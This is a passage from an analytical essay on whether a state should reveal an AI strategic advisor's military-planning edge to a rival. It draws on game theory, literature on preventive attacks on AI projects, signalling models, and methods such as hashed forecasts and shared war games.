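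Powell also describes a route to war that requires no shift in power. Peace can be expensive if each side has to keep paying to deter the other. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or produce some form of dictatorship. In the strait, if A and B expect to spend more than 20 between them on guarding against each other, and a war would end that spending, at least one of them prefers the war. Disclosure could start such spending. B can toss a coin to choose the line of attack almost for free, but it may also feel that it needs decoys, new communications and a larger fleet.

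### How likely is a preventive attack?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that attacks on AI projects are close to inevitable if any state bids for dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built superintelligence alone might dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of it might endanger them, so in either case the rivals would want to stop the project. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

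They describe a ladder of attacks that starts with spying and moves up to covert sabotage, such as an insider tampering with training data or a hacker quietly making a training run go badly. Open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants come next, followed by missiles and then wider hostilities. They think defence is impractical, because burying a data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and would still leave it exposed to insiders and hackers. On this view, rivals can always stop a dangerous project, and states that understand this will not attempt one.

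An AI advisor could fall far short of superintelligence and still change who wins a war over a strait. B might not fire a missile to stop such an advisor, but it might well use hackers. The lower rungs of the ladder are therefore more relevant here, and they give A another reason not to advertise a system it is still training.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to accept inspections, which are meant to prevent attacks by letting rivals tell a threatening project from an ordinary one. Inspecting AI advisors would be difficult, because the model that plans A's fleet movements may be much the same as the one that plans its bus timetables. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue more generally that military and civilian AI are nearly indistinguishable, and that inspections intrusive enough to tell them apart could reveal secrets worth stealing.

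Critics of MAIM doubt that a rival would know when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons. First, chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, since better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that it had built cheaply. Second, progress may come too quickly for spies to report it in time. Third, progress takes place in many laboratories at once, which makes it harder to track. Fourth, the spying a rival would need to do could itself provoke a crisis, and it is hard to distinguish from technology theft.

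A state that cannot see a rival's AI progress clearly may miss a real breakthrough or attack when there is none. In an example from AI Frontiers, American officials see China stockpiling chips and prepare to sabotage what they believe is a superintelligence project, but China is only planning a national cloud computing service. Disclosure could help prevent such mistakes if A has no large advantage and can show this. If A is about to gain one, a convincing demonstration gives B the evidence of a breakthrough that it lacked.

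In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the American research organisation RAND adds that the threat is not believable. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious threshold for starting an attack. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned that a standing threat to attack over such unclear evidence could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

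Mazarr expects AI to improve in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one state the power to dominate. The example with three yearly steps supports this view. He also lists strategic decision-making among the fields too complex and too subject to chance for much greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. If he is right, a decisive advisor advantage is unlikely to appear, and A and B's problem is mostly hypothetical. He acknowledges that leaders who believe otherwise might still act on that belief.

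At least some American analysts want their government to think about intervention in advance. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, recommends that policymakers run a scenario exercise on blocking China's path to artificial general intelligence, to work out when and how the United States might intervene. This is far from recommending an attack, but it suggests that intervention is no longer a fringe idea.

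Fearon's 2025 chapter contains the main argument against panic. B's leaders might strike early because they fear for their country's survival, but Fearon thinks AI will not make B's nuclear weapons vulnerable if they can already survive an attack. To disarm B, A would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores all at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Even a nearly perfect missile defence would not be enough, because B could deliver bombs by other means, such as smuggling. Fearon concludes that a rival's lead in AI does not justify a dangerous response.

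Fearon's argument covers B's survival better than it covers the strait. He accepts that AI could help a state seize marginal territory that people value for nationalist reasons, and an island in a disputed strait seems to be an example. Nuclear weapons still help by increasing the losses from war. Suppose each side would lose 50 in a war, and fighting now is worth 150 to B. If A can dictate terms later, peace is worth only 125 to B and B attacks anyway, because the greater losses from war also let A demand better terms. If they split the later gains evenly, peace is worth 175 and B waits. Fearon's account favours the even split, since a nuclear-armed B can always raise the risk of escalation and A cannot simply dictate terms.

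He also thinks a deliberate nuclear first strike is less likely than one that grows out of mutual fear in an intense crisis. A demonstration that would be harmless when tensions are low might therefore be dangerous when B's forces are already on alert.

B's leaders might not share Fearon's view of the technology. Karl Mueller, also of RAND, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders believe about it. Mueller says AI can lead to war only if it makes leaders more interested in using force and they also decide that force is a good idea given the likely consequences. Leaders often decide it isn't, because the harm from a major war between great powers is so obvious. He is more worried about small or deniable attacks, which look safe but may escalate.

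He advises the leading state not to oversell the military potential of its AI if its rival is insecure. He doubts that the American government could follow this advice even if it wanted to, because companies seeking investment make most of the claims about AI. B may therefore first hear about A's advisors from a salesman who exaggerates their abilities.

The newsletter Import AI interprets Burdette and Demelash's findings to mean that advanced AI makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It argues that explaining the technology properly to policymakers could therefore increase the danger, but that leaving them uninformed seems irresponsible. A faces a similar choice about whether to inform B's leaders, but has much less influence over how they interpret what they hear.

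### Can A promise to hold back?

B attacks in the first example because it expects A to exploit its strength later. A could try to persuade B that it won't. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint, by which they mean a believable assurance that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten another state's survival, even if it could easily do so. Like Fearon, they are concerned with survival, which is a larger matter than fair terms over a strait, but both kinds of promise face the same obstacles.

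Patell and Guest distinguish two ways to make the promise believable. A can give B evidence that it does not want to exploit its advantage, or it can change its future choices so that exploiting the advantage would be unattractive or impossible. They identify two problems with the usual diplomatic method, which is to accept a loss, or the risk of one, that an aggressive state would not accept.

Patell and Guest call one difficulty the power-shift problem, in which a penalty that looks large today may look trivial once A is much stronger. In the strait example, suppose A promises to bargain later as if the odds were still even. It gets 160 of what is at stake in the future if it keeps its word, and 235 if it breaks its word and dictates terms. Only a penalty above 75, three-quarters of everything at stake today, would hold it back. Damage to A's reputation might not be that large a penalty.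 Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country gained from it.

The type-shift problem is that A's intentions may change, either because a new leader takes over or because the current one has a change of mind. Standard models leave this out by treating a state as permanently aggressive or restrained. B might correctly believe that A's president is sincere and still worry about the next one. It may also think that overwhelming power would corrupt whoever held it. A's behaviour today is weak evidence of how its leaders would act then, because nobody in A's government has ever had so much power.

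Even so, Patell and Guest think that restraint may be easier than these problems suggest, because a real rival would not know whether a decisive advantage was technically possible, whether the United States was about to get one, or whether it would use one aggressively. Restraint only has to reduce the rival's fear enough to keep it from attacking, and it may not have to last for ever if the rival expects to catch up.

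Disclosure reduces this slack. If A dictates the later terms, B attacks once it is more than two-thirds sure that it will face a stronger and exploitative A. Suppose B gives a probability of one-half to each of three independent propositions: that the advantage is possible, that it is on its way, and that A would exploit it. B then puts the risk at one in eight and waits. If A proves the first two propositions, the risk rises to one-half. B still waits, but a hostile speech or an election in A could now be enough to make it attack. A therefore needs to offer credible assurance about its intentions when it discloses its capability, and preferably before.

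A could also give up some of its strength. In the example, B would wait if A's later chance of winning were at most 0.73 when B sets the later terms, or at most 0.67 when A does. A would have to give up about 2 to 8 of the 25 percentage points that its advisors add. It might do this by handing B a militarily important part of the strait, so that the concession also makes B stronger later. Peace would then be worth up to 210 to A, compared with 190 from a war now. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for actions that would make it very hard for a state to exploit its power later. B would have to be able to see that A could not reverse the concession.

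Other proposals put more weight on protection. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each disperse and harden its systems so that an attack would fail anyway. Similarly, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. These measures can conflict with restraint because, as Mueller points out, a state cannot both protect itself fully and reassure a rival by staying vulnerable. If A keeps backup copies of its advisors, B has nothing to gain from a surprise attack, but its later prospects are also worse.

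### Catching up

B may prefer to copy A instead of attacking it. Mueller thinks China might be content to let American companies reach advanced AI first, then steal or imitate what they built and put it to better use. An attack would interrupt the research China hoped to exploit. CNAS likewise advises Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) is the closest formal treatment of how disclosure may prompt rivals to try to catch up. It is about AI laboratories, and one of its motivating cases is Anthropic's April 2026 warning that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. Such a warning reaches the people who can fix the flaws, but also competitors, who may conclude that they are falling behind.

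In Ding's model, one laboratory has private evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish it. The laboratory also knows whether its research is advanced, which the warning does not directly reveal. Publishing takes an amount of effort that varies from case to case. Outside defenders respond to a warning by reducing the danger, which benefits the laboratory. A rival laboratory then chooses whether to keep its planned pace or speed up. It wants to speed up if the first laboratory is probably advanced, because there is then a valuable lead to contest. Since dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects, a warning is indirect evidence that the first laboratory is advanced.

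An advanced laboratory loses more than a less advanced one when its rival speeds up, so it stays silent more often. The rival understands this and discounts the warnings it sees. For illustration, suppose that 60 percent of laboratories with evidence of a danger are advanced, and that the rival will speed up only if it thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that the laboratory is advanced. A warning is worth 7 to the laboratory that issues it, and the effort of issuing it counts as a loss of between 0 and 20, with every value equally likely. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 6 and a less advanced one loses 2.

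If the rival ignored every warning, advanced and less advanced laboratories would warn equally often, and the rival would regret not speeding up. If it sped up after every warning, so few advanced laboratories would warn that speeding up would waste money. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. Advanced laboratories publish warnings 20 percent of the time and less advanced ones 30 percent, so half of the warnings come from advanced laboratories, and the rival is indifferent between speeding up and not.

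Now suppose a government rewards publication, and a warning becomes worth 10.5. The two kinds of laboratory then publish 30 and 45 percent of the time. Half of the warnings still come from advanced laboratories, but the rival now speeds up after three-quarters of them. Ding highlights this result because an observer who looked only at the warnings would see more of them, all accurate and from the same mix of senders, and could miss the faster race. A confidential channel to defenders can reduce the number of public warnings that provoke a reaction, but it is of limited use to A because B is the audience A wants to deter.

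The model applies only partly to A and B. A state hopes disclosure will deter its rival, whereas a laboratory hopes it will bring help with a danger. More importantly, A would reveal its progress outright. If an advanced laboratory in the example had to prove that it was advanced, its rival would speed up every time, and the laboratory would publish only 5 percent of the time instead of 20. So the model probably understates how much a state with a real but vulnerable lead would prefer silence. The model also suggests that B should not infer from A's silence that A has nothing to hide.

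All this assumes that the rival can still catch up. If it can't, Ding notes, the effect reverses and news of progress discourages the rival from investing, since there is nothing left to win. Advanced laboratories then have more reason than others to disclose their progress. For A and B, this would favour disclosure if A's lead were too large to close, and silence if B could close it with a determined effort. A would need to know which kind of lead it had, and B would need to agree. DeepSeek's success in 2025 gives B reason to think that most leads can be closed.

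Unlike a laboratory, a state that cannot catch up can go to war. If B learns, before A has gained its full advantage, that its own research will never match A's, B may see force as the only remaining way to avoid years of bad terms. A lead that B can close in a few months is less frightening to B, but it encourages B to race and gives A a reason to fight before the lead is gone.

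## Theory: when ambiguity or a disclosure rule fixed in advance works better

Disclosure can start a race or provoke an attack because B learns that A is ahead, or soon will be. A could instead leave B guessing, or fix a disclosure rule before it knows how good its advisors are.

### What ambiguity can achieve

In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) model a big power facing a small power that may have secretly built advanced weapons. The small power decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail, and then whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. The big power then decides whether to attack.

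The big power's leader may be a dove, who does not want to attack, a hawk, who attacks whether or not the small power has weapons, or an opportunist, who attacks only if the small power is probably unarmed. The small power may be normal or "crazy", meaning it might share its weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can find weapons but cannot tell which kind of government owns them.

If inspections always reveal the truth, an unarmed small power is an easy target for opportunists, so it always tries to arm. If it refuses inspections, some opportunists hold back because it might be armed, so it has less need to arm. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt". One of their examples is Saddam Hussein, who told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove the doubt abroad, because he thought removing it would embolden his enemies.

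Suppose half of big-power leaders are doves, 40 percent are opportunists and 10 percent are hawks. Suppose also that a weapons programme succeeds half the time and costs 45 percent of what the small power could expect the weapons to save it in a war. Under ambiguity, the big power attacks 45 percent of the time. If attacks were more likely, every small power would try to arm, which would make more opportunists hold back. At a lower rate, normal small powers would not arm, so more opportunists would attack.

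To complete the example, suppose 10 percent of small powers are crazy. Attacking an armed state lowers the big power's payoff by an extra 10, while leaving the state armed lowers it by 2 if the state is normal and 30 if it is crazy. Opportunists gain between 0 and 5.2 from attacking, with every value in that range equally likely, and doves would not attack even a crazy state.

| | Inspections always reveal the truth | Full ambiguity |
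|---|---|---|
| Small power tries to arm | 100% | 51% |
| Small power ends up armed | 50% | 26% |
| Big power attacks | 30% | 45% |

With these numbers, every kind of big-power leader prefers ambiguity because it halves the chance of facing an armed opponent. The small power prefers inspections unless its weapons would undo most of the harm from an attack. Ambiguity reduces arming in this example but makes war more likely.

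Baliga and Sjöström find that ambiguity benefits every kind of big-power leader only when arming is moderately expensive. If arming is very expensive, the small power will not arm even with inspections, so the big power gains nothing from ambiguity. If it is cheap, the small power will probably arm anyway, and some opportunists would rather know whether it has. Doves and hawks do not need this information and care only about discouraging the weapons programme. In one version of the model, both therefore send conciliatory messages while some opportunists demand inspections, so a conciliatory message is poor evidence of peaceful intentions.

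In the strait, A has the secret, so it takes the role of the small power. Much of the benefit of ambiguity disappears because A has already built its advisors. Even a state that had not built them might do so anyway, since the same AI is useful for civilian work. Ambiguity also protects a state with ordinary advisors, so it is worth more to that state than to one with excellent advisors, which would want B to know how good they are.

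An armed small power might keep quiet because revealing its weapons could convince the big power that the small power is crazy. That reason does carry over, because if A reveals a decisive advantage, B may conclude that A intends to use it.

A may have another reason for ambiguity if it has more than one rival. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country facing one adversary that would attack if the country were weak and another that would strike first if the country were becoming strong. Under some conditions, the country does best to leave both unsure of its strength. If a third state feared A's rise, a demonstration that deterred B could provoke that state to strike first.

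### Is uncertainty itself the danger?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that states miscalculate mainly because they are uncertain about rivals' AI, and less because of what the AI can do. She considers the period before artificial general intelligence arrives the most dangerous and compares it to 1945–1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

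Kreps would prefer development to move quickly, with enough transparency for governments to follow one another's test scores and computing use. Rivals could also adopt common methods for simulating crises without sharing their systems. If their AI systems gave similar forecasts of a blockade's consequences, diplomats could use those forecasts as a starting point.

The example above includes the danger she describes. Of every 100 big-power leaders, 35 are opportunists who attack under ambiguity but would hold back if they saw that the small power was armed. Her remedy would help B if it overestimated its chances in a war, but less if it correctly feared that it was falling behind, since more information would confirm that fear. In the nuclear precedent, both superpowers also later built arsenals that could survive an attack, which may have calmed them as much as better information did.

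B would learn about A's models in general from the transparency Kreps has in mind, but little about the quality of their strategic advice. She concedes that a state that becomes transparent while its rival stays secretive may be at a disadvantage.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, give a further reason for caution. In their model, states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology can go faster by neglecting safety, which risks a disaster for everyone. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but they may take greater risks to win when they learn they are close. The model's risk is an accident rather than a war, but B might react to a demonstration in much the same way.

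### Why silence can give A away

Ambiguity is hard to maintain if A can prove its strength. Suppose A's advisors are ordinary, good or excellent, which gives A a 0.50, 0.55 or 0.75 chance of winning, and B considers all three equally likely. War reduces each side's payoff by 30, enough that A would rather settle than fight in every case below. B concedes the share that would split the gains from peace evenly, given its best estimate of A's strength.

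If A always stays silent, B puts A's chance of winning at the average, 0.60, and concedes 60. An A with excellent advisors can get 75 by proving it, so it does. B now knows that a silent A has good or ordinary advisors, and concedes only 52.5. An A with good advisors can get 55 by proving it, so it does too. Only an A with ordinary advisors stays silent, and it gets 50, which is what B would concede if it knew the truth. Economists call this unravelling.

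Leakage can stop it if proof of the advantage helps B find countermeasures, which can cancel some or all of what the advisors add to A's chance of winning.

| Most that countermeasures can take from A | Excellent A gets with proof | Good A gets with proof | Who stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 55 | Ordinary only |
| 10 | 65 | 50 | Ordinary and good |
| 20 | 55 | 50 | Ordinary and good, perhaps excellent |
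| 25 | 50 | 50 | All three |

When countermeasures can take 20 from A, the outcome depends on what B expects. If B expects even an A with excellent advisors to stay silent, such an A gets 60 from silence and has no reason to speak. If B expects it to reveal its strength, silence yields only 52.5, so A does better to prove its strength and get 55. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, so a state that wants to stay ambiguous may benefit from a long habit of saying nothing about its capabilities, good or bad.

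Unravelling also requires B to believe that A could prove its strength if it wanted to. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists doubt about this among the known reasons why unravelling fails. B currently has good reason to doubt it, because even A finds its advisors' foreign-policy advice hard to grade. B can therefore infer very little from A's silence. If somebody invents a reliable test that both sides know about, B will be able to infer more, and A could lose its ambiguity without doing anything.

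A's advisors may make it harder for A to hide weakness by staying silent. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* describes a game in which an AI's silence reveals that the defender it serves is weak. Strong and weak defenders are equally likely. Without the AI, the attacker cannot tell which it faces, so it launches only a minor attack and the defender's payoff is 2. With the AI, a strong defender gets 3, but a weak one suffers a major attack and gets −10. The average payoff is then −3.5, so the defender does worse with an AI that serves it faithfully than with no AI.

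Another game in the same paper shows that private advice can also hurt the defender. The defender can bet on which of two situations it is in, or decline to bet. Without advice it declines, the attacker responds with a move suited to a cautious opponent, and the defender gets 3. An AI that privately tells the defender which situation it is in makes betting worthwhile. The attacker knows about the AI, expects the bet and chooses a different move, so the defender gets only 2.

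Both results depend on the payoffs, and in other games an informed advisor helps. But they show that B may react simply because A has advisors, before learning anything about their quality. This is a reason to hide that A's leaders use such advisors, or to make a binding commitment that the advisors will never comment on A's strength. In the first game, that commitment would restore the defender's payoff to 2.

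### Choosing a rule before knowing the answer

A commitment to silence is one rule that a state can adopt before it knows its own position. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that require a state to send a signal. In its model, a defender holds something that a challenger wants. Only the defender knows whether it values the thing enough to fight for it (high resolve) or not (low resolve). The defender can take a costly action, such as a military exercise, before the challenger decides whether to attack.

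Without a rule, the action has to require a large enough sacrifice that a low-resolve defender would not copy it. In one of their numerical examples, a low-resolve defender values the prize at 0.8, and a convincing show of resolve would deter 40 percent of challengers. A convincing bluff is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to that defender, so a high-resolve defender has to give up at least that much to stand out.

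Now suppose the defender adopts a binding rule before it learns its resolve. The rule requires the action if resolve turns out to be high and forbids it if resolve is low. Because a low-resolve defender can no longer bluff, the action only has to be visible. The defender can therefore use the least burdensome action available, which takes 0.1 in the example.

The rule with the smallest average loss can reverse the signal's usual meaning. If the defender has an 80 percent chance of high resolve, a rule that makes high-resolve defenders give up 0.1 loses 0.08 on average. A rule that makes low-resolve defenders give up 0.1 instead loses only 0.02, and the challenger learns just as much. The challenger then takes a small exercise as a sign of low resolve and inaction as a sign of high resolve. In the model, the reversed rule is better whenever high resolve is more likely than low. A defender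 that knew it had low resolve would not choose to hold the exercise, so the rule has to be binding.

Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws or automated systems could bind a government in this way. They see a partial precedent in the American DEFCON system, which links levels of threat to predefined military preparations. During the Cuban missile crisis, the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Soviet Union would immediately notice any reduction. However, a president can change the alert level at will, and the model requires a rule that leaders cannot override.

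The rule uses fewer resources than an expensive signal but does not make war less likely. With either, war happens only when a high-resolve defender meets a challenger that nothing would deter. The rule does reduce the risk of war compared with public threats that a leader could abandon with only modest political damage. Such threats allow bluffing, and a challenger that suspects a bluff may attack a defender that is not bluffing.

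The model is about willingness to fight, and it assumes both sides already know the defender's chance of winning. A is hiding that chance, so the results do not transfer directly to AI advisors. If B learns how good A's advisors are, it can make them less useful, whereas learning how much A cares about the island does not let B make A care less. A cheap signal would save A the cost of an exercise but would not protect it from countermeasures.

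B must also trust that A has followed the rule. If a law required A to announce that its advisors had passed some threshold, somebody would have to test them, and B would have to believe the result. The rule stops A from bluffing about the result, but it still requires a good test.

A reversed rule might help A if B already thinks that A's advisors are probably excellent. A could commit in advance to making an announcement only if its advisors turn out to be ordinary. B would then infer from A's silence that A was strong, and A would not have to give a demonstration that B's engineers could study. But B could still start choosing its lines of attack at random, and the rule would work only if B believed that A would really admit to having ordinary advisors.

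The timing of the decision matters for capability too, particularly if both states adopt the same rule. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be the one that develops decisive advisors, if either does. As before, a state that hides the advantage and goes to war expects 65 and its rival 15. Disclosure followed by countermeasures leads to a settlement of 60 to 40.

| | State with the advantage | Its rival | Average |
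|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, then war | 65 | 15 | 40 |
| Disclosure, then settlement | 60 | 40 | 50 |

Before either state knows which of them will get the advantage, both prefer a rule that requires disclosure, since each can expect 50 points instead of 40. Once one state has the advantage, it would rather stay silent. War destroys 20 points, while countermeasures only move part of the stake from one state to the other, so the rule would be attractive in advance even if leakage were much worse, as long as the rule prevented the war. But states may already have a fair idea of who is ahead by the time they take the problem seriously.

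A disclosure rule can also be selective. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* describes a game with four equally likely situations. In two of them only the defender's choice matters, and in the other two only the attacker's does. If an AI publicly announces the situation every time, the defender wins half the time, the same as with no AI. If the AI announces it only when the defender alone can use the information, the defender wins three-quarters of the time. This suggests a rule under which A reveals its advisors' general planning skill, which B cannot easily counter, but not how well they predict B's moves.

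### Disclosing only to a rival that has bound itself

A would have less to fear from disclosure if B first gave up the ability to misuse what it learned. DiGiovanni and Clifton analyse this possibility with an example of two countries on the verge of war over territory. The first country offers a division of the territory without knowing whether the second is strong or weak. If it thinks the second is unlikely to be strong, it makes an offer that only a weak country would accept.

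A strong second country could admit inspectors to prove its strength, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. The first country doesn't know which of two places to attack, and it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. If it learned which place was weak, it would attack. The strong country therefore refuses inspection, rejects the low offer and goes to war. An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), shows that without the weak point a strong country would choose to prove its strength, and refusing inspection would again reveal weakness.

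The proposed solution is a device that discloses the information only if the other side has made certain commitments. Here, the first country would have to commit to making an offer that a strong country would accept and to leaving the weak point alone. If it did, the device would disclose everything and the two countries would settle. Otherwise, the first country would learn nothing.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that devices of this kind can support any achievable outcome that gives each side at least as much as it could expect if the others tried to punish it. This includes every such outcome in which neither side wastes anything on war. The devices must avoid an endless loop in which each one's choice depends on the other's. In a version for computer programs, each program simulates the other but has a small chance of cooperating without checking further. This eventually ends the chain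 of simulations, but it lets a program that cheats gain slightly.

Future AI systems might do this by placing copies of themselves in a sealed computing environment. The copies could inspect each other's full code and report only what both sides had agreed to release. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the environment would delete its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current institution or AI system has the transparency and ability to commit that this requires. Two states would also have to agree on who builds the environment.

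In the strait, A might disclose on condition that B first commit to conceding 75 if the advisors prove decisive and 50 if they prove ordinary. If the advisors were decisive and the agreement held, A would get 75 instead of the 65 it expects from silence and war, and B would get 25 instead of 15. B could not use what it learned to bargain A down, since it would already have agreed to the terms.

A promise not to develop countermeasures would be much harder to enforce, because A can see whether B has attacked a weak point but not whether B's generals are making decisions by coin toss. Conditional disclosure is therefore most promising if it settles the whole dispute at once. If A and B expect another dispute, A has to allow for what B has learned from the disclosure.

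### Revealing an advantage during a crisis

All these arrangements take time to set up, and A may have none in place when B's ships start moving towards the island. In the CSIS study *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu (2024) use a formal model to examine when a state should reveal a secret military capability during a crisis. They identify three reasons, which they call revealing to substitute, to reduce risk and to compensate, and explain in the full text when each applies.

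When a state is much stronger than its rival realises, it demonstrates a capability as a substitute for more direct military pressure. In a crisis over Taiwan, for example, an American government confident of its superiority might show China a new weapon instead of making a larger show of force. The rival's intelligence services have to notice the demonstration and understand what it means, so the state needs to know how they work.

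When the two sides are about equally strong, a state may reveal a new capability to reduce risk. In this case the challenger is gambling, perhaps because its leaders are in trouble at home and think they have little to lose. Revealing the capability reminds them that the gamble could fail and gives both sides time to negotiate.

When events elsewhere have made a state look weak, it reveals capabilities to compensate. Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to show off new weapons more often than the United States because its army has performed poorly in Ukraine. Such displays deserve some suspicion, since a state that has just lost prestige has the most reason to exaggerate.

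The strait scenario best fits revealing to substitute, because the fleets look equal but A is much stronger. But B must also understand the demonstration, which is much harder with an AI advisor than with a missile test, and in a crisis B may have only days to decide whether A is bluffing.

Jensen and colleagues warn that revealing a capability too early lets a rival copy or counter it, while waiting too long wastes its competitive value. During a crisis B has less time to develop countermeasures, which favours waiting. But some countermeasures, such as deciding by coin toss, take no time to develop, and B's forces may already be on alert. If A plans to rely on a late demonstration, it should at least prepare one in peacetime that B's experts could check quickly.

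## Technical methods: proving an advisor's skill without showing how it works

B's experts will want evidence they can test themselves, while A will want to reveal nothing that helps B copy or counter its advisors. Five existing methods partly satisfy both sides. Nobody designed them for advice to national leaders, and most work better on other problems.

### Outputs that anyone can check

Some problems are hard to solve, but their answers are easy to check. Finding the two factors of 8,051 by hand takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97. The same is true of numbers with hundreds of digits. If A published the factors of such a number, B could confirm them almost instantly but would learn very little about the system that found them.

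Mathematical proofs now work in a similar way. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, says that Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took months to verify. Mathematicians can avoid this by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, reports that its platform helped Anthropic's AI model Claude produce a Lean proof of the same theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

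A could not fake such a proof, but it could lie about where the proof came from. B cannot tell from the text how much people helped, how much computing the work took, or how many other problems the system failed to solve.

Strategic advice rarely has a check like this because, as with the concession on fishing rights, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Chess problems are an intermediate case. Anyone can confirm a forced checkmate by going through every possible reply, but this method doesn't work for a naval blockade because nobody can list all the replies to it.

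Some parts of planning have checkable answers. A could publish a timetable that moves a million tonnes of cargo between its ports with fewer ships than B's planners thought possible. B could confirm that the ships fit the berths and that the totals add up. B would then know that A's system plans well when no enemy is attacking the ships.

### Sealed forecasts

Nobody can check a forecast when it is made, but events eventually settle it. A therefore needs to show that it made the forecast beforehand. It may not want to publish early, because publication could change the event. A cryptographic hash solves this problem. It is a function that turns any text into a short string, in such a way that nobody knows a practical method of finding two texts with the same string. The procedure has three steps:

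1. A writes down its forecast, for example that a certain government will fall by 1 June, and adds a long random string.
2. A publishes the hash of the whole text.
3. After 1 June, A publishes the text, and B checks that it produces the same hash.

Without the random string, B could hash the "yes" and "no" versions itself and see which one matched.

The hash stops A from changing a forecast but not from choosing which forecasts to open. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible sets of answers, so A could seal all 1,024 and later open only the one that turned out to be all correct. A could also cheat less blatantly by sealing 200 forecasts, getting 140 right, and opening 96 of those along with 24 of the wrong ones, which would make an accuracy of 70 percent look like 80 percent. To prevent this, the two sides have to agree on the list of questions first, allow one sealed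 answer to each, and count any answer that A fails to open as wrong.

A should not write the list either, because it could choose easy questions or questions about events it controls, such as its own naval exercises. B could write the list, or the two sides could draw questions at random from a larger pool.

They also need enough questions. Suppose that B's best forecasters get 70 percent of such questions right and that A's advisor gets 80 percent. B wants at most a 5 percent chance of passing an advisor that is really no better than its own forecasters. A wants at least an 80 percent chance of passing if its advisor is as good as it says. The usual approximation for the number of questions is

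*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 119,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values that a standard normal variable exceeds 5 and 20 percent of the time. With 120 questions, A passes if it gets at least 93 right. An advisor with 70 percent accuracy would get 84 right on average, and one with 80 percent accuracy would get 96.

Smaller advantages take many more questions to prove, about 500 to tell 75 percent from 70 percent. The formula also assumes the questions are independent, but ten questions about the same civil war are not. If the list consisted of such groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers in the same group, A would need about 230 questions instead of 120. Collecting that many and waiting for the events could take months, so A would have to start well before a crisis.

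A good score shows that A's government can forecast well, but not that an AI system made the forecasts, since a team of experts or a well-placed spy could produce the same result. No state is publicly known to have used sealed forecasts to impress a rival, although the method needs no new technology.

### Matches in a shared war game

A and B could instead play a simulated war, after agreeing on the map, forces and rules. B's officers would command one fleet, with whatever help they liked, and A's system would command the other. This would test planning against an opponent who is trying to win, which is closer to what A needs in the strait than forecasting elections.

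The closest examples are two public contests, neither of which was a warning from one state to another. In 2020 the American defence research agency DARPA staged simulated dogfights in which an AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. In 2022 Meta's system Cicero, which negotiates in English, finished in the top 10% of players in an online league for Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and betrayal.

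DiGiovanni doubts that a match would persuade a sceptic. If B starts out thinking A is very unlikely to be strong, it will probably treat A's win in a small war game as a bluff and expect A to do worse in a real, large-scale war.

Suppose B thinks there is a 5 percent chance that A has decisive advisors, which would win this game every time, and that half of all states with ordinary advisors could also win it every time by training a system specially for it. However often A wins, B's estimate can rise only to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5), or about 10 percent. In the earlier example of B's gamble, B keeps making the low offer that risks war until its estimate reaches 5/9, or about 56 percent, so A's wins would not change B's offer.

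B's doubt is about the game itself, so making the game harder to prepare for helps, while playing more matches doesn't. If B chose a new scenario on the morning of the match and thought only one ordinary state in fifty could win it, a single victory would raise B's estimate to 72 percent.

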